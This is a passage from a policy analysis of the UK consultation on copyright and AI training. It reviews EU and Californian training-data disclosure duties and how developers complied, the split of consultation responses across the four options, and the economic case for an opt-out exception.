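- other information, such as whether they used customers' data or synthetic data, how they handle opt-outs, and how they remove illegal content.

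The summary must be comprehensive in scope but need not list individual works, and providers may withhold trade secrets. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* (2025) notes that providers can disclose less about licensed data and must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. The Commission regards the template as a minimum and encourages companies to disclose more.

The template also requires providers to list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether this meant 10% for each type of content or 10% overall, or how to measure the size of the content. A company could choose whichever reading revealed less. On any reading, the rule favours right holders with large websites, such as newspapers and picture agencies, who can usually afford to investigate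 for themselves.

Firms that adapt an existing model have less to disclose. According to Pinsent Masons, they need only disclose the data they used for the adaptation and name the original model. This would have helped many British start-ups. A legal research firm that had fine-tuned a model on court judgments could have described its data in a paragraph.

### How well have developers complied?

The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might extend this grace period by presenting new models as updates to old ones.

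In March 2026, during the year without enforcement, Tech Policy Press reported that three of the largest companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had not published the required summary using the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that each company might be waiting for another to go first. That would make sense if publishing a frank summary exposed a company to lawsuits that a silent competitor avoided.

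The number of published summaries rose around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for and grades them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 in early August, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, showed 80 by early December. Some of the increase reflects new models and more searching. But the largest companies had ignored a legal duty while nobody could fine them, which is a poor sign for the voluntary approach that many technology firms wanted in Britain.

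The tracker also lists 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, need a summary but do not appear to have one. This number is open to dispute because one summary can cover closely related models. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a second one if Sol was built on Luna without significant changes.

The content of the summaries is a bigger problem. The lab grades each one for transparency and for usefulness, with a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By December it had graded 64. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above a C for usefulness, and most got a D+. The grades depend on the lab's own view of what a useful summary contains, but the omissions it described in August are easy to check:

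- None of the providers named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for domain names.
- Most said they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. Common Crawl issues a new version every so often, so a photographer needs to know which one to search.
- Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so site owners could not tell which ones to block.
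- Some wording committed the company to nothing. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content.

The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the documentation for its models.

Most of these documents are therefore little more useful to the photographer with 40 pictures than the general summary in the first row of the table. Similar British rules would have formally met the government's promise of transparency, but she still could not have told whether a company had respected her opt-out.

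The summaries for seven models have the top grade for usefulness, and they come from much smaller developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. This weakens the claim that small firms cannot manage detailed disclosure, but does not refute it. A developer that plans to publish its sources can choose data that is easy to describe, an option not open to a company that has already scraped much of the web.

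#### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second request, followed by a fine.

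The European Commission does not plan to check summaries against the training data, but it can act on complaints or on alerts from its panel of independent scientists, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which an employee who knows what the company trained on could put to good use. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that a summary was false, since the summary is often the only information they have.

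The EU's rules may still change. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that the European Commission was consulting until 3 November on several copyright questions, including the use of protected content in AI.

### California's AB 2013

California's simpler law, the Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), came into force in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post on their websites a "high-level summary of datasets" used to develop the system. They must give the datasets' sources and owners, and state whether the datasets were bought or licensed and whether they include material protected by copyright, trade mark or patent or are entirely in the public domain.

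The law has no specific rules on crawlers, so it is less useful than the EU template to a photographer whose pictures a company took directly from the web. The statement about copyright will rarely tell her much either, because any large collection of recent web pages contains protected works and an honest developer will nearly always answer yes. The ownership rule is similarly weak, because the owner of a dataset may own none of the pictures in it.

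Both laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if they offer their systems in the market that the law covers. The UK government expects British right holders to benefit from these disclosures without UK legislation. By the same reasoning, a British copy of the EU template would have added little for companies that already publish EU summaries, and would mainly have affected developers that serve the UK but not the EU.

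### What respondents wanted

Over 90% of those who answered question 17 agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material. Creative businesses and individual creators submitted most of the responses, but technology companies also generally favoured more openness. The agreement was broad partly because the question was vague. "Sources" could mean the name of a large web archive or the URL of every photograph, and respondents disagreed when the government asked for details.

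#### Detail and trade secrets

Many in the creative industries wanted to be able to trace individual works. The News Media Association asked for file names, digital object identifiers (permanent reference codes for documents) and the name of the publisher whose site the developer had scraped. RELX supported a public list of everything a developer had taken in and argued that this would let businesses using the model judge the quality of its data. The British Copyright Council called for "granular and enforceable" measures.

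Technology companies preferred high-level disclosure. TechUK, their trade association, argued that AI models differ too much for one detailed rule, and warned of security risks. UK Interactive Entertainment, which represents the games industry, worried about trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Its members own a lot of copyright themselves, so not every creative business wanted the fullest disclosure.

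Some respondents proposed a two-tier compromise. Developers would publish a list of their datasets, and right holders could ask for details about individual works to check for a specific breach. They based this on the *subject access request* in data protection law, which lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them.

The two-tier scheme protects trade secrets well. The photographer could give the company her web address and learn which of her 40 pictures it had used, and competitors would never see the nearly 200 million other entries. The company would still have to do most of the record-keeping, because it would need a searchable index of every file to answer her. Someone would also have to decide how much suspicion justifies a request. If she had to show evidence of a breach first, she would still be unable to find out whether the company had used her pictures.

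#### Crawlers

Respondents disagreed less about web crawlers, and most supported more transparency. Right holders wanted to know who ran each crawler, what it was for, when it had visited and who later received the data. The last item is the most valuable, because it would let a photographer who finds a crawler in her website's records identify the developer that received her work. Cloudflare said companies should have to state a crawler's purpose and provide contact details.

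Most large AI companies already publish information about their crawlers, so a legal duty to publish crawler names would require little extra work from them. The duty would make using an unnamed crawler a breach of the law in itself, so a site owner could report one without proving how their pictures were used. It would not stop the disguised crawlers that publishers complained about.

#### Cost to small firms

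Many creators thought disclosure would take little work because developers must already know what they trained on. One wrote, "It would merely be keeping a record of what they are doing already!" The Startup Coalition replied that checking works by hand was a "luxury" its members did not have, and that new companies would leave the market.

Neither side's argument holds for every company. A company that collects its own data can save the addresses as it goes, at very little cost, but one that buys a dataset or adapts another firm's model may never have had the information. The EU's lighter rule for adapted models deals with part of this problem, and a similar rule could let small firms rely on documents from their data suppliers.

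Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, said that in its experience documentation was not an undue burden with the right tools. It also cited research showing that its best-documented datasets were the most downloaded, though people may take more trouble to document datasets that are already popular.

The government asked for figures in Question 21, but the impact assessment put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option. It said strict rules might lead companies to withhold models from the UK, but noted that leading developers had not withdrawn from the EU over its transparency requirements. Most of those developers have disclosed little there, so their staying is better evidence about the burden of publishing a vague summary than about the burden of publishing a detailed one.

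#### Legal compulsion

The creative industries mostly wanted a legal duty to disclose, enforced by a regulator, and many wanted it to cover every model on sale in the UK, wherever the developer had trained it. Some preferred a code of practice, backed by damages or regular audits. Technology companies generally favoured voluntary commitments, or what the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called "light-touch regulation". The department thought option 3 might need a new regulator, but did not know who would pay for it.

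Opinion on the EU's approach was mixed. Several AI providers liked the idea of one set of rules for the UK and the EU, while others feared that small firms would have to comply with two sets. Many creative businesses expected the EU system to be ineffective, and most of the summaries published since then have proved them right.

The government brought the two sides together in a working group on 2 December 2025. Participants agreed that disclosure should be "meaningful and actionable" but did not agree on how much detail this required. Ministers later chose to develop best practice before considering legislation.

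#### Disclosure without an exception

Right holders also objected that the government had made transparency part of option 3, so they would have had to accept the exception to get it. They argued that developers should have to disclose their sources under existing copyright law, a demand that the House of Lords took up in 2025. The government's own reasoning supports them. If creators must know what a company copied before they can enforce an opt-out, they must also know it to enforce their present right to refuse.

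Developers had a reason to want the exception in place before they had to disclose their sources. With option 3 in force, a company could have published a complete list of its sources and shown that most of the copying was lawful. Under the present law, a company that has trained a commercial model in the UK on unlicensed works might reveal its own infringements by publishing such a list.

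## How did respondents divide?

Most respondents said AI developers should need a licence in every case, and very few chose the government's preferred plan. The government has published two sets of figures, which differ because they count different responses.

### The two official counts

The UK government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted only the online responses in the December 2025 progress statement. For the March 2026 report, officials also reviewed the emails and tried to record which option each sender preferred.

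| Preference | Online only (December 2025) | Online and email (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Option 0: do nothing | 7% | 10% |
| Option 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Option 2: broad exception | 0.5% | No figure given |
| No preference | 1.5% | No figure given |

Among online responses, 3% is about 300 and 0.5% is about 50. OpenAI's response was probably one of the 50, since it answered through the survey and preferred option 2.

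The emails lowered the figure for option 1 partly because people who wrote in did not have to pick an option. Furniture News told designers that "a simple email or letter on headed paper will suffice". If the March percentages are shares of all 11,520 responses, only about 430 emails backed option 1, and a similar number backed option 0. Nearly 500 more either preferred option 2 or had no clear preference. Rounding could change each estimate by about 100, but the split would still differ greatly from the online survey, where respondents chose option 1 over option 0 by more than 12 to 1.

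The most likely explanation is that people who emailed and people who answered the survey wanted much the same thing. An email asking ministers to leave copyright alone looks like support for option 0, but someone with the same opinion could choose an option to strengthen copyright on the survey. The department thought the emails generally reflected the same sentiments as the survey answers.

### Who answered

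People choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those who expect to lose something have the most reason to. Individual creators and the creative industries sent most of the responses, far more than technology firms did. The figures therefore can't show what share of the public, or even of all creators, opposed the plan.

Over 3,000 responses, which the department put at just under a third of the total, followed template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had circulated. Officials recorded each copy as a separate response. A member of a writers' forum also passed on a template and official guidance from an authors' collecting society shortly before the deadline, in the thread *UK Govt consultation on AI and Copyright*. ACID, a trade body for designers, offered to help its members respond.

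The templates don't account for the result, though. Even if 3,800 responses were copies, about the most that "just under a third" allows, and all of them chose option 1, removing them would leave option 1 with about 72% of the remaining responses and option 3 with less than 5%. Removing them all is a harsh test, since a person who sends a template may well agree with it.

The percentages also give every response equal weight, so one illustrator's email counted as much as the submission from the trade association techUK. Some creators were in effect represented several times. Directors UK (2025), for example, sent its own response and referred officials to those of the British Copyright Council and other bodies it belongs to. Businesses that use AI but don't build it or own much copyright are harder to find in the figures, and the government accepted that the responses might not cover every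 sector that uses AI.

Besides counting the responses, about 80 officials read them, without using AI, and recorded the themes and proposals in each. An unusual argument from a single university could therefore reach ministers even if thousands of other respondents had sent identical letters. Some AI developers, academics and research groups also opposed option 3, so the number of responses from the creative industries was not the only evidence against it.

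### Creators: consent first

Many in the creative industries objected on principle. UK Music told the consultation that "consent must be obtained, never assumed", according to the UK government. On this view, even a perfect opt-out would be wrong, because composers should not have to act to keep a right they already have. InPublishing reported that Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in a Lords debate whether shopkeepers should have to opt out of shoplifters.

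In her comparison, she assumes that unlicensed training is already unlawful. That is broadly right for commercial training in the UK but was disputed for training elsewhere. The British Copyright Council rejected the government's claim that the law was ambiguous. The Financial Times argued that the existing law supported investment in human work and that AI developers and creative businesses needed each other.

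The second objection was about money. UK Music expected an exception to cost its industry millions in licensing revenue. The Publishers' Association cited a report that AI developers spent only 0.1% of their budgets on licences, and thought this share could grow if copyright became easier to enforce. Creators also feared that models trained on their work without payment would produce work that competed with theirs. These concerns applied to option 2 as well, and Sony Music Entertainment thought the two exceptions would be equivalent if the opt-out did not work.

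Respondents from almost every creative sector raised the burden of opting out. The Motion Picture Association, whose members are large studios, raised it on behalf of right holders with fewer resources. Respondents who used one template said that small creators were "the least likely to reserve their rights" and the most exposed to competition from AI.

Creators agreed less about whether licensing was working for them. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions. The Association of Independent Music had heard of only a few smaller developers approaching independent labels. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and photographers among others, said that large AI firms were hard to engage and that few deals had benefited individual creators. It expected even agreed licences to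 pay very little. A rule requiring licences would therefore have let individual creators refuse the use of their work, but might not have brought them much income.

The National Union of Journalists supported none of the four options. It wanted an opt-in, either for individuals or through collective licensing, according to *‘Unsustainable status quo’* (Maher, 2025), a Press Gazette survey of published responses. The magazine publishers' association, the PPA, also wanted permission and payment. It asked the government to stop companies from tying a publisher's visibility in search results to its participation in AI training. Otherwise, publishers that depend on search traffic could have a legal right to refuse but lose too much traffic by using it.

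### What supporters of option 1 wanted changed

Many of the 81% who supported option 1 were content with existing copyright law and wanted it enforced rather than made stricter. The UK government found that the stronger measures they sought mostly concerned enforcement, above all requiring developers to disclose what they had used. The News Media Association's chief executive, Owen Meredith, told Press Gazette that the law was already clear and that "what is missing is robust enforcement and transparency requirements".

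The consultation had no option for keeping the present law and adding disclosure requirements, as Baroness Kidron pointed out the day after it opened. Respondents who wanted that had to choose between option 1, which went further than they needed, and option 0, which didn't go far enough. The 81% and 10% who chose these options are therefore best read together, as roughly nine in ten respondents who opposed any new exception.

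Few respondents asked Parliament to narrow the existing exceptions for temporary copies and non-commercial research. The British Copyright Council thought the conditions on temporary copies already ruled out commercial crawling for AI. The Alliance for IP agreed and wanted the Intellectual Property Office to confirm this in an official notice.

Demand was stronger for action on models trained abroad, where option 1 would have made the biggest change. The Publishers' Association argued that offering a model in the UK was already infringement if the developer had trained it abroad on works with UK copyright. The High Court later rejected that reading for models that contain no copies of the works, and Getty appealed. Other right holders wanted new copyright rules for models trained abroad, but many preferred regulation like that in the EU's AI Act. The IP Federation, which represents innovative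 industry, opposed new copyright rules for these models. It thought the UK should level the playing field by becoming a better place to develop AI.

### Large developers: too little left to use

OpenAI wanted an exception but opposed this one, and its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) explains why. OpenAI argued that if right holders could opt out easily and collectively, as the government had promised, most copyright material might become unavailable. Developers would then need licences for most of what they used, as under option 0, but would also have to pay to comply with new disclosure rules. Only the richest companies, or those that already held a lot of data, would be able to train advanced models.

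OpenAI placed itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer. The same document mentions its plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the US, which makes it a weak example of a company that could not afford licences. But the argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's finances, and it is stronger for a start-up.

OpenAI also objected that an opt-out from data mining would block uses that don't compete with creators, such as translation, spam detection and medical research. It preferred option 2, with three conditions:

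- developers must use lawfully obtained copies;
- they must not distribute the copies or use them for anything else;
- they must take reasonable steps to prevent infringing output.

The conditions would have ruled out training on pirated books, which was one of the creative industries' grievances, but they would not have let an author refuse to have their work used for training. OpenAI answered that developers still buy access to content in countries with broad exceptions, and gave examples such as archive footage and the display of current news. Those deals mostly cover material that isn't freely available or services that need a publisher's cooperation, so they offer little reassurance to an illustrator whose drawings anyone can download.

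Anthropic preferred option 2 too. It told the government that legal certainty would help improve AI safety, reduce bias, increase competition and encourage companies to develop more advanced models in the UK.

Opponents of option 3 on both sides called it "unworkable", but for different reasons. They included the BBC, the British Copyright Council and OpenAI, which is quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *UK AI and copyright consultation*. Creators predicted that few people would manage to opt out, so that option 3 would become option 2 in practice, while several large developers predicted that so many would opt out that it would become option 0.

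No one had the evidence to settle this, and the government described "significant uncertainty" about how many works would remain available. Both sides could have been partly right, since well-maintained sites were already more likely to block AI crawlers. Developers might have lost the newspapers and picture libraries they valued most, while individual artists who had never heard of the scheme might have lost control of their work.

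The conflict made option 3 very hard to fix. A simpler, broader opt-out would have addressed the creators' practical complaint but made the developers' complaint worse by removing more material from training. A narrow opt-out that only crawlers could read would have had the reverse effect. Neither would have satisfied people who objected to having to opt out at all.

Developers and right holders also disagreed about American fair use. Many developers cited it as a model because they thought it permitted training. Some right holders also preferred it to an EU-style opt-out, but they did so because they expected American courts to interpret it narrowly.

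### Start-ups

The Startup Coalition also chose option 2. It told the government that only this option would bring the UK closer to its competitors in AI, and that the others would entrench the advantages of the "tech giants". It added that companies would train on British works somewhere whether or not right holders opted out. TechUK's smaller members reported difficulty getting data at scale.

Start-ups had a better case for changing UK law than the large companies that also wanted it changed, because small British firms are less able to train models abroad.

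The benefit of option 2 to such a firm would have depended on the data it needed. The exception would have let a start-up copy a million public web pages, but it would not have given it access to a private archive of medical images. Many firms that adapt models need specialist collections like that archive, and they would still have had to pay for access. Once they had lawful access, they could have mined the contents without a further licence.

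### Those who accepted the opt-out

Support for option 3 was small but varied. The IP Federation wanted the government to introduce it "without delay". The Law Society thought a clearly defined exception with an opt-out in line with EU rules could meet the government's objectives. RELX said that, with the right safeguards, the plan could bridge the gap between right holders and AI providers.

Several supporters of option 3 saw it as a second choice. Walker and Verseckaite (2025), in *AI, creativity, and copyright*, set out techUK's view that option 2 would give the UK's AI sector the strongest advantage. They called option 3 "a big compromise" for the technology sector and "the very minimum" needed to compete with the EU and other countries. The government recorded this as the view of some of techUK's members. The association also attached conditions: software must be able to detect an opt-out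 when it collects the data, the law must say what counts as a reasonable effort to comply, and copyright duties must not extend to models trained abroad.

Google (2025) likewise described option 2 as "the most competitive option" but said right holders should have choice and control. It proposed an amended version of option 3 that would keep the existing exception for non-commercial research and add one for commercial research. It also warned against "excessive transparency requirements", although transparency was meant to help make option 3 acceptable to creators.

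Google and the government disagreed about what the opt-out was for. Ministers expected right holders to opt out and then sell licences. Google, as Maher reported, rejected "the framing of rights reservation as a licensing mechanism". It argued that publishers could refuse to let it train on their work but had no right to payment, and that no single piece of content was necessary to a model. A right to refuse normally lets its owner ask for a fee, so the legal distinction between refusal and payment is weaker than Google made it sound. Google's argument was more worrying for creators as a commercial forecast, because a photographer who opted out might find that nobody wanted to buy a licence.

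Open Future was unusual in preferring option 3 on its merits. In its response, Keller argued that option 2 would favour AI developers too much and leave authors with no way to exercise their rights, while option 1 would go too far the other way and make many routine kinds of data processing depend on licences. Most works online have owners who don't actively manage them, partly because copyright lasts so long and the threshold for protection is low. Under option 1, a researcher might have to ask permission from people who could not be found or would never reply.

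This is the best argument for making permission the default, and it doesn't depend on attracting AI investment. Keller also pointed out that journalists mine data when they analyse documents for a story, and that those at commercial news companies cannot use the existing research exception. But he claimed that an opt-out would leave right holders who wanted to exercise their rights no worse off than a licensing rule would. This is true only if they know about the opt-out and can apply it wherever their works appear.

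Even supporters of option 3 disagreed about disclosure. Keller wanted legally binding rules at least as demanding as the EU's, whereas Google worried that disclosure would go too far.

### Researchers, libraries and life sciences

Academics and research bodies had no common position. Some wanted option 2, the broadest exception. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE, 2025) argued that "the right to read is the right to mine", and that wider access to data would reduce bias in AI. OpenUK (2025), which represents open technology in the UK, also preferred option 2. It complained that an official review had already called for greater certainty in 2011.

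BILETA, an association of academics in law and technology, chose option 2 because it considered option 3 too complex. Like many creators, it worried about unmarked copies of works whose owners had opted out, and it called seeking out such copies "opt-out shopping". But it concluded that the UK should drop the opt-out and keep the exception.

Other researchers opposed option 3 for reasons closer to the creators'. Clementine Collett, in the response from BRAID (2025), a research programme on responsible AI, objected that the plan put the technology industry's uncertain growth ahead of a creative sector that was already clearly contributing. Lees and Pavis (2025) wrote *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* for a network that includes academics, creative firms and AI developers. They thought option 3 was unlikely to meet its objectives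 in its current form.

Researchers at RAi UK (2025), a responsible AI programme, criticised a broad opt-out but were also wary of option 1. They warned that strict copyright without balanced exceptions could favour large technology and media companies over smaller ones. Armstrong reported that Neil Maiden of City St George's, University of London, feared an opt-out could harm universities, law firms and other users of AI by making them more dependent on expensive American companies.

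Libraries and life science companies were concerned mainly with how copyright rules affected their own work. According to the UK government, the Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance wanted the existing research exception to cover partnerships between public bodies and private companies. The BioIndustry Association, three-quarters of whose members are small or medium-sized businesses, said that uncertain terms of use made it hard to use datasets with AI. It argued that people who had lawfully acquired information should have the same right to analyse it by machine as to read it. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to research, objected that an opt-out would make people pay again for material they could already read lawfully.

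Many of these respondents wanted an exception for particular uses, the most popular alternative to the four official options. Legal academics Emily Hudson and James Parish suggested reforms to support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" rather than "look-alike essays … and images". One developer of large AI models proposed stricter conditions for generative uses than for other uses. Some broadcasting and distribution organisations were open to an exception for AI that performs a task without generating new content. A smaller group proposed a levy on AI systems. The Centre for Intellectual Property Policy and Management at Bournemouth University thought this would let developers use works without negotiating for each one, while still paying creators.

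A research exception has to deal with models that are built for research and later sold. CREATe (2025), a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, proposed allowing works to be used freely during research and development, with licensing and transparency duties once a product reached the market. Similarly, RELX wanted official guidance on the existing research exception to state that anyone who trains a model for non-commercial research must get licences from the copyright owners before selling it.

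## Would the exception have attracted AI investment, and at what cost to creators?

The economic case for option 3 started from legal certainty, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described in the consultation's foreword as "required for long-term growth in both sectors". The Intellectual Property Office set out the rest of the argument in its summary assessment of December 2024. It ran roughly like this:

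1. The exception makes clear which works a developer may copy without a licence.
2. Developers in the UK get more training material, more cheaply and with less risk of a lawsuit.
3. More of them train their models in the UK.
4. The UK gains investment, and better AI tools raise productivity across the economy.

Creators would gain separately, because a developer that wanted a reserved work would have to buy a licence.

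The office rated the overall effect of option 3 as positive but did not quantify it. It rated only this option, which ministers already preferred, and most of its evidence was anecdotal. It stated its assumptions, including that the exception would increase access to data, the UK's AI sector would become more competitive, licensing revenue would not fall, and opting out would not be too burdensome. Critics of option 3 disputed all four. The positive rating follows from these assumptions and adds little to them.

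### Would the law have been more certain?

The Intellectual Property Office cited estimates that an intellectual property case in the High Court costs each side between £250,000 and £1 million, which few start-ups or illustrators can risk. Option 3 would have removed much of that risk for works whose rights holders had not opted out. Developers would still have had to identify those works, and courts in the EU disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out. The UK's plan to list accepted formats would have helped if the formats worked.

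It is unclear how much business the present uncertainty prevents. In official survey data cited by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 3% of firms called regulation a barrier to adopting AI, and 37% of those named copyright, or about 1% of all firms. A survey by the consultancy Public First for Microsoft found that 39% of firms that already mine data saw legal risks as a barrier to using more AI. This figure is higher partly because it covers the firms most exposed to the problem, and because "legal risks" include much besides copyright. But the department points out that AI adoption could be worth so much that even a small increase would matter.

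### Two scenarios for the opt-out

The benefit to developers would have depended on how many works stayed available. The UK government described two scenarios in March 2026, and an invented dataset shows how they differ. Suppose a British developer finds 10,000 articles and pictures on the open web and needs any 8,000 of them to train a model. All the numbers in this table are made up:

| Owners | Items | Opted out if take-up is high | Opted out if take-up is low |
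|---|---|---|---|
| News publishers and picture agencies | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Professional writers, artists and photographers | 3,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 5,000 | 2,700 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

With **high take-up**, the developer can use 3,000 items freely and needs licences for another 5,000. Publishers and agencies can supply 1,900 of these under a few contracts, but the developer would have to find and negotiate with the owners of the other 3,100 one at a time. This is better for the developer than current law, which requires permission for all 8,000, but it may still find it easier to train in the US. The government thought the effects in this scenario "may not be that different to the status quo". A large company might fill the gap with data from other sources, but a start-up probably could not.

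If few right holders opt out, the developer has its 8,000 items without needing any licences, so the result is close to option 2, the broad exception. The publishers and agencies that opted out can still offer licences, but they will be "competing with free", as right holders told the government.

The Intellectual Property Office had explained in 2024 how free material affects the price of a licence. A developer buys a licence only if the work is worth more to it than the fee plus the cost of arranging the deal, and the owner sells only if the fee exceeds their own costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a good photograph of a cat would add £1 to the value of a model and a free snapshot of another cat would add 95p. The developer would pay at most 5p for the better picture, so it would not buy a licence if the deal cost 10p to arrange. The office expected curated photographs of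 rare breeds to sell better because they are harder to replace. It also expected news publishers to earn more if all the mainstream press opted out, since a chatbot that answers factual questions depends on news reporting.

The low take-up scenario looks a lot like the outcome ministers hoped for, in which the big publishers opt out and most other material stays open. The difference is why the professionals left 2,700 of their works unreserved. The scheme has worked as intended if they didn't mind AI training, but they have lost control of their work if they minded and couldn't manage the opt-out. The number of available works is the same in both cases, so a large supply of training data would not have shown that option 3 was a success.

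The limited evidence suggests a mix of the two scenarios. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites one estimate that 79% of top news sites already have some protection against AI scraping, but says that only a minority of all sites are fully protected. It planned to monitor how many right holders opt out in the EU.

### Where developers choose to train

Even if the exception had made plenty of material free to use, developers would not necessarily have trained their models in the UK. Developers choosing where to train also consider computing capacity, energy costs, support for small firms and copyright law in the other countries on their list. The UK government concluded that an opt-out exception "may not be decisive" for many companies, and that firms already based abroad might see little reason to move. Some developers had trained overseas on licensed British datasets,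 so avoiding licence fees cannot have been their only reason for going abroad.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology knew of no frontier model training in UK data centres. According to figures it cited from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, UK-based companies developed about 11% of "notable" models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The department thought copyright was probably one barrier, along with energy costs and access to computing power.

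These figures are weak evidence against UK copyright law, which hardly changed over the period, though Parliament relaxed it slightly in 2014 for non-commercial research. The amount of data and computing power that a leading model requires, however, grew. A strict copyright rule may matter more as datasets grow, but expensive electricity also matters more as models need more computing power.

Research and training can also take place in different countries. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in the UK but has trained frontier models abroad. The department estimates that developing such models added about £2 billion to the UK economy in 2024. The UK therefore already has many of the research jobs, and a new exception would mainly have helped it compete for the training itself.

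Option 3 would not have put the UK ahead of its main competitors. The EU already had an opt-out exception, and developers interpret American fair use as allowing them to train without respecting opt-outs. The UK would have gained an advantage only if other countries became stricter.

Start-ups gave other reasons for wanting to leave. In a survey by Tech Nation, which supports technology companies, around one in three UK AI start-ups were considering relocating. Over 25% cited better funding and access to a larger market, while over 10% cited regulation, which covers much more than copyright.

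OpenAI told the consultation that American copyright law had made it possible to invest there, and that a "straightforward copyright regime" would give companies the certainty they needed before spending billions in the UK. This is first-hand evidence from a company that makes such decisions, but OpenAI was arguing for option 2, so its statement hardly supports the plan ministers preferred.

The government has other means of attracting AI companies. CMS reports that the October 2026 Budget included a "Data Centre Covenant" and £700 million in funding for AI projects.

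### What smaller British firms stood to gain

The exception might have mattered more to the many British companies that adapt existing models, since they are less able to train abroad. Some also need relatively little data. The UK government gives the example of Low-Rank Adaptation, a technique that is faster and cheaper than standard training because it trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. A start-up using it might have found enough unreserved text on the open web even if most publishers had opted out.

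Public First found that 19% of the UK firms it surveyed already did some form of data mining, and that 74% of those considered external data essential to their business. These answers show demand for data, but not how much of it the firms could have found on the open web. According to official survey data, about 44% of firms that use AI rely on ready-made external software, compared with around 22% that use AI developed in-house. The exception would have made little difference to firms that rely on ready-made software, because UK copyright law does not stop them from using foreign chatbots.

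ACT, a trade body for small technology firms, reported that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK had had launches delayed, and that over a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could not tell how much of this was due to copyright. It has since asked for better evidence on fine-tuning and specialised models through its regular study of the AI sector. This is sensible, because an exception had the best chance of helping in these areas.

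### The March 2026 impact assessment

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to assess the economic effects of all four options. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its assessment on 18 March 2026. Officials used academic and official research, surveys and statements from respondents to describe how each option would affect copyright owners, AI developers and AI users, including small businesses. They did not estimate the costs or benefits in money or choose a preferred option.

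They compared the options with two possible futures in which UK law stays the same:

- **Limited licensing.** Developers go on training in permissive countries and rarely pay for material on the open web.
- **Expanding licensing.** Foreign court rulings, new laws or better blocking tools lead developers to buy more licences.

Option 3 would attract the most investment if licensing expands, which is also when it would cost creators the most. The UK might then become one of the more permissive places to train AI, which would attract more developers, but creators would lose fees they would otherwise have earned. If licensing stays limited, the exception would have little effect because developers can already use British works abroad without paying. They would have little reason to move, and creators would have few fees to lose.

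The department's main findings were:

| Option | Creators and other right holders | AI developers | Businesses and people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | Licensing grows, at a speed that depends on foreign law and blocking tools | Copyright still restricts large-scale training in the UK | Adoption continues, with copyright as one of several obstacles |
| 1. Licensing in all cases | Income may rise, but less if developers leave the UK market | Significant costs, and probably still no frontier training | Possibly higher prices and fewer models |
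| 2. Broad exception | Probably a loss, of uncertain size | The most favourable option | Adoption may grow |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | A gain or a loss, depending on opt-outs | Better than now, but less attractive than option 2 | Adoption may grow, by an uncertain amount |

The risk that developers would leave under option 1 has some precedent. In 2024 Meta withheld a Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But the department estimated worldwide sales of AI training datasets at about £2.2 billion, around 1% of global investment in AI. That suggests licences are affordable at present, though it is a poor guide to what they would cost if developers had to pay for everything they now use without one.

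#### The figures and what they measure

The assessment does contain some very large sums. The AI sector contributed about £12 billion to the UK economy in 2024 and could contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. Officials reached this range by taking £11.8 billion and applying six years of growth at either 10% or 40%, rates they based on earlier technologies from railways to mobile phones:

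- £11.8 billion × 1.10⁶ ≈ £21 billion
- £11.8 billion × 1.40⁶ ≈ £89 billion

The department also used estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to calculate that AI adoption could add £55–140 billion to the economy in 2030. All of these figures estimate how much AI might be worth in total, but the department had no reliable way to say how much of that value depended on any of the four copyright options.

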